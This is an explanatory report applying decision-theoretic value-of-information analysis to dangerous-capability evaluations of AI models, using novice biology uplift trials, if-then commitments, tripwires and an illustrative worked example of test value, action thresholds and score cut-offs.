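# Value-of-information analysis of early warning signals for dangerous AI capabilities

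## Early warning signals and the decisions they serve

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as guiding an amateur through producing a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on new models, hoping to learn about a danger early enough to respond. An early warning signal is an observation, usually a test result, that raises the probability that a dangerous capability is present or near. Escalation is the burdensome response to such a signal: stronger safeguards, restricted access, a delay or a halt.

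Value-of-information analysis, a method from decision theory, compares how well a decision maker can expect to do with and without a piece of information. The difference is the most that the information is worth. For capability evaluations, the method can help determine how much the testing is worth and how probable danger must be before a signal should trigger escalation.

### A test with novices in a laboratory

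CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, classifies a skill as dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". One constraint on biological weapons is that few people know how to make them, so evaluators want to know whether a model can supply the missing expertise.

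Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied that question in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The tasks modeled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. A randomly chosen half could use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, while the rest had only the internet. Nobody received a protocol or a list of the right materials.

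Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The other results are less reassuring. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI somewhat reduces the chance) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it).

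A cheaper kind of test gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline. The two findings are compatible, since a person can know what to do at a bench and still fail to do it. But anyone deciding what to do about a model now has two measurements of the same danger that point in different directions.

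### From the result to the decision

Someone tests a developer's model, and the result changes how probable the danger looks. The developer then uses the new probability to decide whether to escalate, which affects how much harm occurs and how much money is spent.

The prior is the probability of danger before the result is known, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. How much the two should differ depends on the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it flags a model that has the dangerous capability, and its false alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags a model that lacks it. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, because so few people finished in either group. That is the trial's sensitivity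 to this danger, so it would miss nearly two in three such models. A negative result from it should lower the probability of danger, but not by much.

A test can be worth its cost only if at least one of its possible results would change what the developer does. If a developer will release a model with ordinary safeguards whatever the trial shows, the trial has no value for that decision, however well the researchers ran it. The same is true if the developer is so worried that it will add stronger safeguards regardless.

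Anthropic ran its own trials with novices before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the help the model gave them contributed to the company's choice of a stricter safety level. Participants in the larger laboratory trial used models that were already on the market, and the results came out six months after the last session, too late to inform the release of those models. The results could inform decisions about later models, but the reassuring findings may not apply to them. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials for a DNA assembly task, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. The models had frequently given incorrect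 advice, including several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

A developer, a regulator or a company that sells synthetic DNA might each act on the same evaluation result. Researchers also run evaluations to get better at evaluating, but the benefits come through decisions several years away, so their value is hard to estimate. Even then, an evaluation has to serve some decision. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that test designers should name that decision before building the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a system that could help insiders attack critical infrastructure. If the decision covers only one jurisdiction, and that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the test doesn't need to cover them.

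### Four outcomes

A model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and a test either flags the model or does not. If the developer escalates exactly when the test flags the model, there are four possible outcomes.

An alarm is justified when the test flags a model that is dangerous. Escalation places the same burden on the developer whether the alarm is justified or false, but it avoids harm only when the alarm is justified. After a false alarm, users wait for a harmless model or put up with restrictions on it. Gekker and colleagues also point to a slower harm, since people may no longer trust an overly strict test by the time a real danger appears.

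In a miss, the test fails to flag a dangerous model and the harm goes ahead. The false reassurance is responsible for the harm if the developer would otherwise have escalated out of caution, but it makes no difference if the developer would have released the model anyway. A correct all-clear, in which a harmless model passes, causes no loss beyond the resources used for the test, and it spares a cautious developer the whole burden of escalation.

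When the decision is made, nobody can tell which of these outcomes has occurred. The laboratory trial produced either a correct all-clear or a miss, and its data are not enough to tell which.

### If-then commitments

A test result can change a decision only if someone is prepared to act on it, and a developer with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to dispute an inconvenient result. One remedy is to decide on the response before testing. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes developers committing in advance that if a model has a certain capability, they will delay it until certain safeguards are in place.

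In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model that can give a malicious novice a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon by advising them. The novice has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, where terrorists are very unlikely to get at them. A developer who cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

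Part of the commitment's appeal is political, because people who expect the capability soon and people who think it will never come can both sign it. The first group expects the safeguards to follow soon, and the second expects to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment also fixes in advance which result leads to which action, and without that link nobody can work out what the test is worth. Gekker and colleagues want the thresholds agreed at the design stage for a related reason, which is that arguing about them does far less damage before the results are in than after.

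Capabilities can be observed only through tests, so this report distinguishes capability thresholds from tripwires. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. From here on, a tripwire is a test result, chosen in advance, that is meant to trigger a stated response. Karnofsky uses the word for the dangerous capability itself.

Developers cannot test continuously, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, and a model might cross a capability threshold between rounds of tests. Developers usually allow for this with a buffer, which they measure in months or in training compute. The buffer begins at an alert threshold, a test result set below the capability threshold to show that the model may be near it. Google DeepMind's own safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety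 Frameworks* (2025), ties the alert to the testing schedule, so that it should go off if the model could reach the critical level before the next round. The drawback of a buffer is that some alerts will concern models that are not yet dangerous. Company policies have changed a good deal since these early versions, and their current triggers need separate treatment.

### Costly tests and cheap ones

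Later in 2024 Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one in the hands of amateurs and one in state programs. Two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research itself. To make the list, a capability had to carry a real chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, Karnofsky adds, the safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits that people lose when a useful model is late or restricted. This is already a decision-analytic criterion, although the estimates behind the list were informal and Karnofsky offered them as a starting point. (Karnofsky also discloses being married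 to the president of Anthropic.)

The more lasting contribution may be the distinction between "limit evals" and cheaper tests. A limit eval is the hardest evaluation that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. To test whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon, it would have the model guide a novice through all of a safe task as difficult as making the real thing. Hong and colleagues came fairly close to this, but they split the work into separate tasks, and their participants did not have to obtain materials. Most evaluations at the time were far cheaper, such as sets of biology questions that a computer can grade.

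The cheap tests are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Answering questions about pathogens is much easier than coaching a novice through making one, so a model that fails the questions would almost surely fail at the coaching. A model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Such tests therefore have high sensitivity but also a high false alarm rate.

The cheap test was enough as long as models kept failing it, but they no longer do. CSIS notes that by 2025 the UK AI Security Institute was reporting models that surpassed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Once every new model passes the cheap test, a developer learns almost nothing from the result and must either pay for something closer to a limit eval or decide without one. If a model does well even on the limit eval, Karnofsky advises assuming a strong possibility that it has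 the capability, and acting on that assumption. His sketch doesn't settle whether the expensive test is worth running in the first place.

### The running example

Little published work applies formal value-of-information analysis to capability evaluations. The closest is a mathematical model by Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They describe a set of tests by how readily it detects each level of danger, then derive how far evaluators will underestimate an AI model's danger and how likely they are to notice that it has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues argue that information about future dangers has large value, but they deliberately leave out harms, and the value cannot be quantified without both harms and costs. Much of the analysis below therefore applies general decision theory to a single invented case.

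A developer is about to release a model. The prior probability that it has a dangerous capability is p = 2%. Escalation costs C = $50 million whether or not the danger is present, and prevents B = $2 billion of expected harm if it is. For $2 million, the developer can buy a test with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. All of these numbers are illustrative.

B is an average, because a dangerous model leads to disaster only if someone misuses it and succeeds. The $2 billion could, for example, reflect a one-in-five chance of a $10 billion catastrophe.

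| Outcome | Danger present? | Test flags the model? | Response | Loss, not counting the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified alarm | Yes | Yes | Escalate | $50 million |
| False alarm | No | Yes | Escalate | $50 million |
| Miss | Yes | No | Release as planned | $2 billion |
| Correct all-clear | No | No | Release as planned | None |

The example is heavily simplified. It has only two states, dangerous and not dangerous, but real ability comes in degrees. Many of the novices with AI, for example, got further than those without it but did not finish. It has only two actions, although a real developer can choose among many safeguards and combine them. It also assumes that escalation prevents all of B. Karnofsky gives reasons to doubt this: users have found ways to persuade models to ignore their restrictions, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the restrictions. The assumption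 raises the calculated value of escalation and of any test that leads to it. Finally, the example treats C and B as losses to the same party, which suits a regulator counting losses to society better than it suits a company.

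## How to calculate what a test is worth

The developer in the running example values the test by comparing the average loss from making the best choice now with the average loss from making the best choice after seeing the result. All the numbers are still illustrative.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer gave the first detailed account of the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), according to *Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2019). They wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for "typical sampling problems", such as deciding how many items in a shipment to inspect before accepting it. Before taking a sample, the analyst works out what the decision maker would believe and do after each possible result, and what that would cost.

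The engineer Ronald Howard explained in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that the value of information to someone making a decision depends on the consequences of the possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. Claude Shannon's information theory, which engineers use to design communication systems, measures how much uncertainty a message removes but doesn't account for consequences. Howard pointed out that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense.

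In the running example, learning for certain whether the model is dangerous removes about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, however large the harm might be. With $2 billion of preventable harm, that knowledge is worth $39 million. With only $40 million of preventable harm, it would be worth nothing, because escalation costs $50 million, so the developer would not escalate even if the model were certainly dangerous.

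### The four measures

Health economists have done the most to make value-of-information analysis a standard procedure. A task force from ISPOR, their professional society, published two reports on it in 2020. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) sets out the steps in order. The analyst first defines the decision, builds a model of its consequences and puts probability distributions on the uncertain inputs. The analyst then calculates the value of information and compares it with the cost of getting it. The companion report, *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), describes ways to compute four measures.

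The formulas here follow Jackson and colleagues, who write them in terms of losses. Let a stand for an action (release or escalate), θ for the unknown facts and L(a, θ) for the resulting loss. E means the probability-weighted average over whatever is unknown, and minₐ means the decision maker picks the action with the smallest loss.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that any information could be worth to the decision:

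EVPI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E{ minₐ L(a, θ) }

The first term is the average loss if the developer picks one action for every case. The second is the average loss if the developer learns the truth first and picks the best action for each case. No test can be more informative than the truth, so no test is worth more than the EVPI. A developer can therefore reject any test that costs more than the EVPI without knowing its accuracy.

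The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one uncertain quantity, φ, exactly while the others stay uncertain:

EVPPI(φ) = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E{ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | φ] }

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a real, imperfect test, before its cost. The formula has the same shape, with the test result y in place of φ:

EVSI = minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E{ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | y] }

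The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is EVSI minus the cost of the test. If it is negative, the developer should decide without the test. If the developer can buy only one of several tests, the best is the one with the highest ENBS.

A clinical trial informs the treatment of many patients, so *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* multiplies the EVSI by the number of patients who could benefit before subtracting the cost of the study. The running example doesn't need this step because it concerns the release of a single model, although a result that also informed decisions about later models would be worth more.

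### Working through the running example

The first step is to find the best decision without a test. Releasing the model carries a 2% chance of a $2 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $40 million. Escalation costs $50 million for certain, so the developer should release.

With perfect information, the developer would escalate only for a dangerous model. It would spend $50 million 2% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $1 million. The EVPI is $40 million minus $1 million, or $39 million.

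For the real test, the developer first needs the probability of danger after each result. If 20 out of 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, the test flags 16 of them at 80% sensitivity. At a 10% false alarm rate, it also flags 98 of the 980 harmless models. So 16 of the 114 flagged models (14%) are dangerous, as are four of the 886 that pass (0.45%).

| Situation | How often | Probability of danger | Expected loss from release | Loss from escalation | Better choice |
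|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 2% | $40 million | $50 million | Release |
| Test flags the model | 11.4% | 14% | $281 million | $50 million | Escalate |
| Test does not flag it | 88.6% | 0.45% | $9 million | $50 million | Release |

The developer then averages the losses from the better choices, weighting each by how often its result occurs. Escalating 11.4% of the time costs $5.7 million on average. Misses, which occur in four of every thousand models and cost $2 billion each, add $8 million. The expected loss is $13.7 million with the test and $40 million without it. The EVSI is the difference, $26.3 million, and subtracting the test's $2 million price leaves an ENBS of $24.3 million.

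So the test is worth about 13 times what it costs, even though 86% of its alarms are false. This is because a justified alarm saves $1.95 billion, while a false one wastes $50 million.

The test is worth $12.7 million less than perfect information. Misses account for $7.8 million of the gap and false alarms for the other $4.9 million, so this developer would gain more from eliminating all misses than from eliminating all false alarms.

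An example of EVPPI needs more than one unknown. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it both knows how to make a weapon and can coach a novice through the lab work. Suppose also that half of models of this kind have the knowledge and 4% have the coaching ability, independently, so the chance of both is still 2%.

A perfect test of knowledge would then be worth $15 million. Half the time it would rule the danger out, but the other half it would only raise the probability of danger to 4%, and the developer would escalate, nearly always for a harmless model. A perfect test of coaching would be worth $38 million, almost as much as knowing everything ($39 million). The values of the two tests add up to more than $39 million because each test makes the other less necessary. No set of written biology questions, however well designed, could be worth more than $15 million to this developer, because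 written questions test only knowledge.

*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* recommends that researchers first find the quantities with the highest EVPPI, then choose a kind of study that measures them, and only then use EVSI to judge a particular design.

### When a test is worth nothing

A developer can be very uncertain about a model and still have no use for a test. ISPOR's *Value of Information Analysis*, an explainer for health economists, illustrates this with two imaginary comparisons of a new treatment with an old one, both with equally uncertain results. In one, the plausible results fall on both sides of the line at which the new treatment becomes worth its price. In the other, they all fall on the same side, so nothing researchers could learn would change the decision.

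For capability evaluations, the boundary between useful and useless tests follows from the example's other numbers. Suppose the developer would release the model without a test. Compared with that, escalating on every flag brings a gain and a loss. Write s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate. The gain comes from justified alarms, which happen with probability p × s and save B − C each. The loss comes from false alarms, which happen with probability (1 − p) × f and waste C each. So:

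EVSI = max(0, p × s × (B − C) − (1 − p) × f × C)

With a prior of 2%, this is max(0, 39s − 49f) in millions of dollars. Keeping the false alarm rate at 10% gives:

EVSI = max(0, 39s − 4.9)

A test's value can't fall below zero because the developer can ignore the result. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state the general theorem that you are strictly better off waiting if you can put off a decision to see the result of a free experiment that might change your mind. The theorem doesn't apply if waiting causes losses, which the developer should weigh against the test's value.

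| Sensitivity | Probability of danger after a flag | EVSI | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 0 | −$2 million |
| 12% | 2.4% | 0 | −$2 million |
| 20% | 3.9% | $2.9 million | $0.9 million |
| 36% | 6.8% | $9.1 million | $7.1 million |
| 80% | 14.0% | $26.3 million | $24.3 million |
| 100% | 16.9% | $34.1 million | $32.1 million |

At 10% sensitivity, the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so it carries no information. At 12%, a flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to 2.4%, and a pass lowers it slightly. But release is still the better choice after either result, so the test has no value, even if it is free. It starts to have value when sensitivity passes 4.9/39, or about 12.6%, and it covers its $2 million cost at about 17.7%.

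These requirements are easy to meet. In the running example, with its 10% false alarm rate, even a test with the 36% sensitivity from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial would be worth $9.1 million.

False alarms can make a test worthless too. If every dangerous model passes an easy set of biology questions, and a pass counts as a flag, sensitivity is 100% and the EVSI is 39 − 49f, where f is the share of harmless models flagged. The EVSI reaches zero when f is about 80%. Above that, a flag is too weak as evidence to justify escalation, and a developer who has only this test should make the same decision as without it.

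### Why a little information may have no value

The flat stretch between 10% and 12.6% is an example of a general result that the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. They showed that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has no marginal value. If more information is worth something, its value must then rise at an increasing rate over some range, whereas economists expect diminishing returns from most goods.

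*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions. They apply to a test whose informativeness can be increased gradually from zero. There must be finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many possible test results. The probability of each result must change smoothly as informativeness rises from zero. Finally, whatever the result of a nearly uninformative test, the best decision must be close to the best decision without a test.

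The running example meets all of these conditions. It has two states and two results, the dial is the test's sensitivity (starting at 10%), and the developer still releases the model after a slightly informative result. The theorem implies only that the value's initial slope is zero, but here the value stays at exactly zero over a range of sensitivities above 10%, because the developer has only two actions. A developer who could adjust safeguards gradually would make a small change after a weak signal and gain from it, though very little at first.

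Chade and Schlee conclude that buyers will not want small quantities of information, and that as its price falls, demand will jump from nothing to a substantial amount. A developer with a bad test may therefore gain nothing by improving it slightly.

The result fails if two actions are tied before the test. In the running example, this happens when the prior equals the action threshold of 2.5%, where release and escalation both cost $50 million. Even weak evidence is then enough to make one action better than the other, and EVSI becomes 48.75 × (s − f) in millions of dollars. Each percentage point of sensitivity above the false alarm rate, including the first, is worth almost $0.5 million.

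A test that provides little information can still be valuable to a developer who is confident in its decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) compares "undecided" decision makers, for whom a little information generally has positive value, with "confident" ones, for whom it generally has none. The exception for confident decision makers is a rare signal strong enough to reverse the decision. In the running example, a test that catches only 1% of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm is worth $390,000, while a test that catches 12% with a 10% false alarm rate is worth nothing. The ratio of sensitivity to false alarm rate has to exceed 49/39, or about 1.26, for a test to have any value in this example.

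*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures the amount of information in a test by how far the test can be expected to move the probabilities (Shannon's measure is one version of this). It assumes that the decision maker gets the most useful test for each amount of information. Information then has diminishing returns throughout, and even the first small amount is worth something. If the decision maker instead gets the least useful test for each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

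Whitmeyer's result is more encouraging for evaluation designers than the original theorem. A team that can gather only a little information should look for an observation that would be rare but decisive, such as a model successfully coaching a novice through the whole of a hard task, rather than a test that slightly shifts the probability for every model.

Adding participants to a trial may not solve the problem either. Chade and Schlee give an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the one before, however many the researchers already have. They concede that their sufficient conditions for increasing returns are strong and that exceptions are easy to construct, but they think such returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model.

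### Assumptions behind the $26.3 million

The calculation treats the developer as risk-neutral, meaning that only average losses count. Fenwick and colleagues note that uncertainty is irrelevant when a risk-neutral decision maker is choosing the best option today. It matters only when deciding whether to learn more first.

Many people would be risk-averse about a loss of $2 billion. A simple way to represent their caution is to give the loss extra weight. If the developer treats it as $3 billion, perhaps because it would threaten the company's survival, then without a test it is better to escalate. The test now helps the developer avoid unnecessary escalation, and its value rises to $32.3 million. But if the developer treats the loss as more than about $11 billion, the test's value drops to zero, because even the 0.45% chance that remains after a negative result is too high and the developer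 escalates whatever the test shows.

The calculation also needs a prior, but the developer only has to settle on an average. If the developer thinks that 1% and 3% are equally plausible, the expected losses and the value of the test are the same as at 2%. Without an average, the value of the test is hard to determine, because it ranges from $2.8 million at a prior of 0.5%, barely more than the test's price, to $23.3 million at 5%.

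Some decision theorists would have the developer keep the whole range of priors and judge each plan by its worst case. With a range from 0.5% to 5%, this means acting as if the prior were 5%. The developer would escalate without a test and would value the test at $23.3 million. But under this rule, whoever proposes the highest prior that the developer is willing to consider determines the decision.

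Standard analyses assume the decision maker will act fully on the result, an assumption that Heath, Brennan and Grimm (2024) call unrealistic in *Health Technology Decision-Making in an Imperfect World*. They separate the value of information from the value of implementation, which is what a decision maker gains by acting more reliably on what the evidence supports.

Suppose the developer in the running example escalates after only half of the alarms because managers dispute the rest, and that they dispute justified and false alarms at the same rate. The value of the test then halves, to about $13.2 million. A perfect test would be worth $19.5 million if half of its alarms were ignored, which is still less than the $26.3 million that the ordinary test is worth to a developer who always acts on it. This developer would therefore gain more from a binding if-then commitment to escalate after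 every alarm than from a perfect test.

### Why health researchers seldom use the method

Medicine has had these tools for decades, but researchers have rarely used them to set priorities or design studies. The Society for Medical Decision Making acknowledged this when advertising a course on the tools in June 2026, and blamed unfamiliarity, results that are hard to interpret, doubts about the assumptions and difficult computations.

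Official demand for value-of-information analysis is small but growing. *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis* (Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, 2024) looked at how Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway assess new health technologies. Only the Netherlands required the analysis, starting in October 2024. According to ISPOR, the Dutch guideline makes EVPI and EVPPI mandatory, and practical applications elsewhere are becoming more common.

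Computation is the least important obstacle for capability evaluations. A health model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, and calculating EVPPI directly requires running one simulation inside another. But *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (2026) notes that faster approximations now exist, and the running example needs only arithmetic.

Other difficulties arise before the calculation begins. *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making* (Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Dutch committee compared two kinds of breast imaging for the national screening program. Some of the barriers concerned the method itself, but others concerned formulating the assessment's objective and building the economic model. Evaluators of AI models face both of these problems with much less data than a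 national screening program has.

ISPOR's explainer also describes an institutional barrier. The bodies that pay for healthcare usually don't pay for research, so an agency may conclude that the evidence for a treatment is too weak but be unable to order a better study. A regulator has the same problem if it calculates that a $2 million test is worth $26.3 million to society but only the developer can run it.

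## When to act, when to test and where to set the score cut-off

A developer with a finished model can release it as planned, escalate immediately, or run the test and act on the result. Which option has the lowest expected loss depends mostly on the probability that the model is dangerous, so the developer can choose by comparing that probability with a few thresholds. The numbers come from the running example and are still illustrative.

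### The action threshold

Leave the test aside for a moment. If the probability of danger is p, releasing the model loses p × B on average, while escalating costs C for certain. The two are equal at the action threshold, p*:

p* = C/B = $50 million / $2 billion = 2.5%

Above 2.5% the developer should escalate. Below it, as at the example's prior of 2%, the developer should release.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a treatment threshold in 1975. In the version given in the National Academies' *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above C/(C + B), where C is the cost of treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit of treating a sick one. This is equivalent to C/B, because Pauker and Kassirer's B is a net benefit, with the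 cost of treatment already subtracted. In the running example, the net benefit of escalating for a dangerous model is B − C, or $1.95 billion. Substituting B − C for their B gives C/(C + B − C), which equals C/B.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm). This form makes it possible to work out from anyone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which implies that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. The developer's 2.5% implies that a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who wants to be 50% sure of danger before escalating implicitly treats the two errors as equally bad.

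The same reasoning works when nobody is willing to assign values to the outcomes. According to the National Academies chapter, many physicians would start blood thinners at a 5% to 10% chance of a clot in the lungs if the patient could not safely have the definitive scan. They are acting as if a missed clot were 9 to 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

*Threshold analysis* (2017) adds to the medical model the possibility that escalation may fail, which raises the threshold. If the stronger safeguards would work only half the time, they would prevent $1 billion of expected harm instead of $2 billion, and p* would double to 5%. Weaker safeguards require more evidence of danger because they prevent less harm for the same cost.

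Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. If the running example's $2 billion reflects a one-in-five chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, the probability of the catastrophe is 0.4%. The developer may use that probability instead, but must then compare it with a threshold of $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.5%. Comparing it with 2.5% would count the one-in-five chance twice, and the developer would not escalate until the probability of danger was five times the correct threshold.

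### The testing interval

Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two more thresholds, one on each side of the treatment threshold. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

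Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, finds both by setting the expected costs of two options equal. The developer can do the same. With s and f as before, and c for the cost of the test, testing and following the result leads to three kinds of loss:

- If the model is dangerous, the developer loses C when the test flags it and B when the test misses it, which averages s × C + (1 − s) × B.
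- If the model is harmless, the developer loses C whenever there is a false alarm, which averages f × C.
- Either way, the developer pays c.

With the example's numbers, and in millions of dollars, this comes to 7 + 435p. Release costs 2,000p and escalation costs 50. Release and testing are equal when 2,000p = 7 + 435p, so the lower threshold is 7/1,565, or about 0.45%. Testing and escalation are equal when 7 + 435p = 50, so the upper threshold is 43/435, or about 9.9%. The general formulas are:

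Lower threshold = (fC + c) / (s(B − C) + fC)

Upper threshold = ((1 − f)C − c) / ((s − f)C + (1 − s)B)

The range between these two probabilities is the testing interval, and the developer's prior of 2% is well inside it. If the prior were 0.2%, danger would be too improbable to justify escalation even after a flag. With a prior of 15%, the developer should escalate without waiting for a test, because even a pass would leave danger too probable to justify release. Whether to test later, to see if the safeguards can be relaxed, is a separate decision.

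The upper threshold came much later than the ideas behind the lower one. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces those ideas back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce considered only cases in which people would otherwise take no precautions. A developer who already expects to escalate instead values the test because it might show that escalation is unnecessary.

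The interval depends heavily on the quality of the test:

| Test | Release without testing below | Escalate without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.45% | 9.9% |
| Same accuracy, but costs $20 million | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Sensitivity of 36% instead of 80% | 0.99% | 3.3% |
| Sensitivity of 95% instead of 80% | 0.38% | 30% |
| False alarm rate of 1% instead of 10% | 0.16% | 10.8% |
| Perfect test, still $2 million | 0.10% | 96% |

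Reducing false alarms mainly extends the interval downward, because a flag is then convincing even when danger seemed very unlikely. The upper end rises mainly when the test misses less, because a pass can then reassure even a worried developer. At 36% sensitivity, as in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the developer should stop relying on the test once its prior probability of danger exceeds 3.3%. A higher price narrows the interval from both ends. At about $34.1 million the two ends meet at a prior of 2.5%, and a test of this accuracy that costs more is not worth buying at any prior.

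In medicine, a good test can be useless for most of the people who might take it. Böttcher and Felder calculate that, on plausible assumptions about the benefits and harms of treatment, testing a man for prostate cancer makes sense only when his probability of having it is between 12% and 63%. German men's ten-year probability of developing the disease rises from 0.4% at age 45 to 6.7% at 75. These probabilities are all below 12%, so on those assumptions none of these men should be tested.

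The best test also changes within the interval. Near the bottom, Böttcher and Felder recommend treating only if two blood tests are both positive, while near the top they recommend treating if either is positive. Similarly, a developer who thinks danger is unlikely needs a test that seldom raises false alarms, but one who is already worried needs a test that seldom misses real danger.

### Where to set the cut-off

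Most evaluations produce a score, such as the share of tasks a model completes, so someone must decide which scores count as a flag. A lower cut-off flags more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones.

The best cut-off follows from the action threshold. The developer should escalate whenever the score raises the probability of danger above p*. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. A prior of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and an action threshold of 2.5% is odds of 1 to 39. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says that the odds after seeing a score are the odds before it multiplied by the score's likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common that score is among dangerous models than among harmless ones. The developer should therefore flag a model when:

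likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × C/(B − C)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 49/39, or about 1.26. The prior is already close to the threshold, so a score justifies escalation even if it is only slightly more common among dangerous models than among harmless ones.

To turn the ratio into a cut-off score, the developer needs to know how scores are distributed. Suppose that harmless models' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centered on 0, dangerous models' scores follow one centered on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score x is then e^(2x − 2), which reaches 1.26 at a score of about 1.11. With that cut-off, the test has a sensitivity of about 81% and a false alarm rate of about 13%. Before subtracting its cost, the test is worth $25.2 million, close to the original test's $26.3 million.

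The cut-off of 1.11 is right only for a prior of 2%:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed | Best cut-off | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.1 | 1.82 | 57% | 3.5% |
| 2% | 1.26 | 1.11 | 81% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.64 | 91% | 26% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 96% | 39% |

The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives a similar example for a slow-growing cancer. Catching a case early adds half a year of life, and a false positive takes away a twentieth of a year. If 10% of the people screened have the cancer, the best cut-off catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best cut-off catches 42% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people.

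This matters for tripwires because developers set them in advance. Suppose a developer chose the cut-off of 1.11 when its prior probability of danger was 2%, and has since raised that prior to 5% because of newer models. A model that scores 0.8 should now trigger escalation, but it would pass under the old cut-off. A developer can keep the benefits of committing in advance by also committing to a rule for lowering the cut-off as the prior rises, or to a date for reviewing it.

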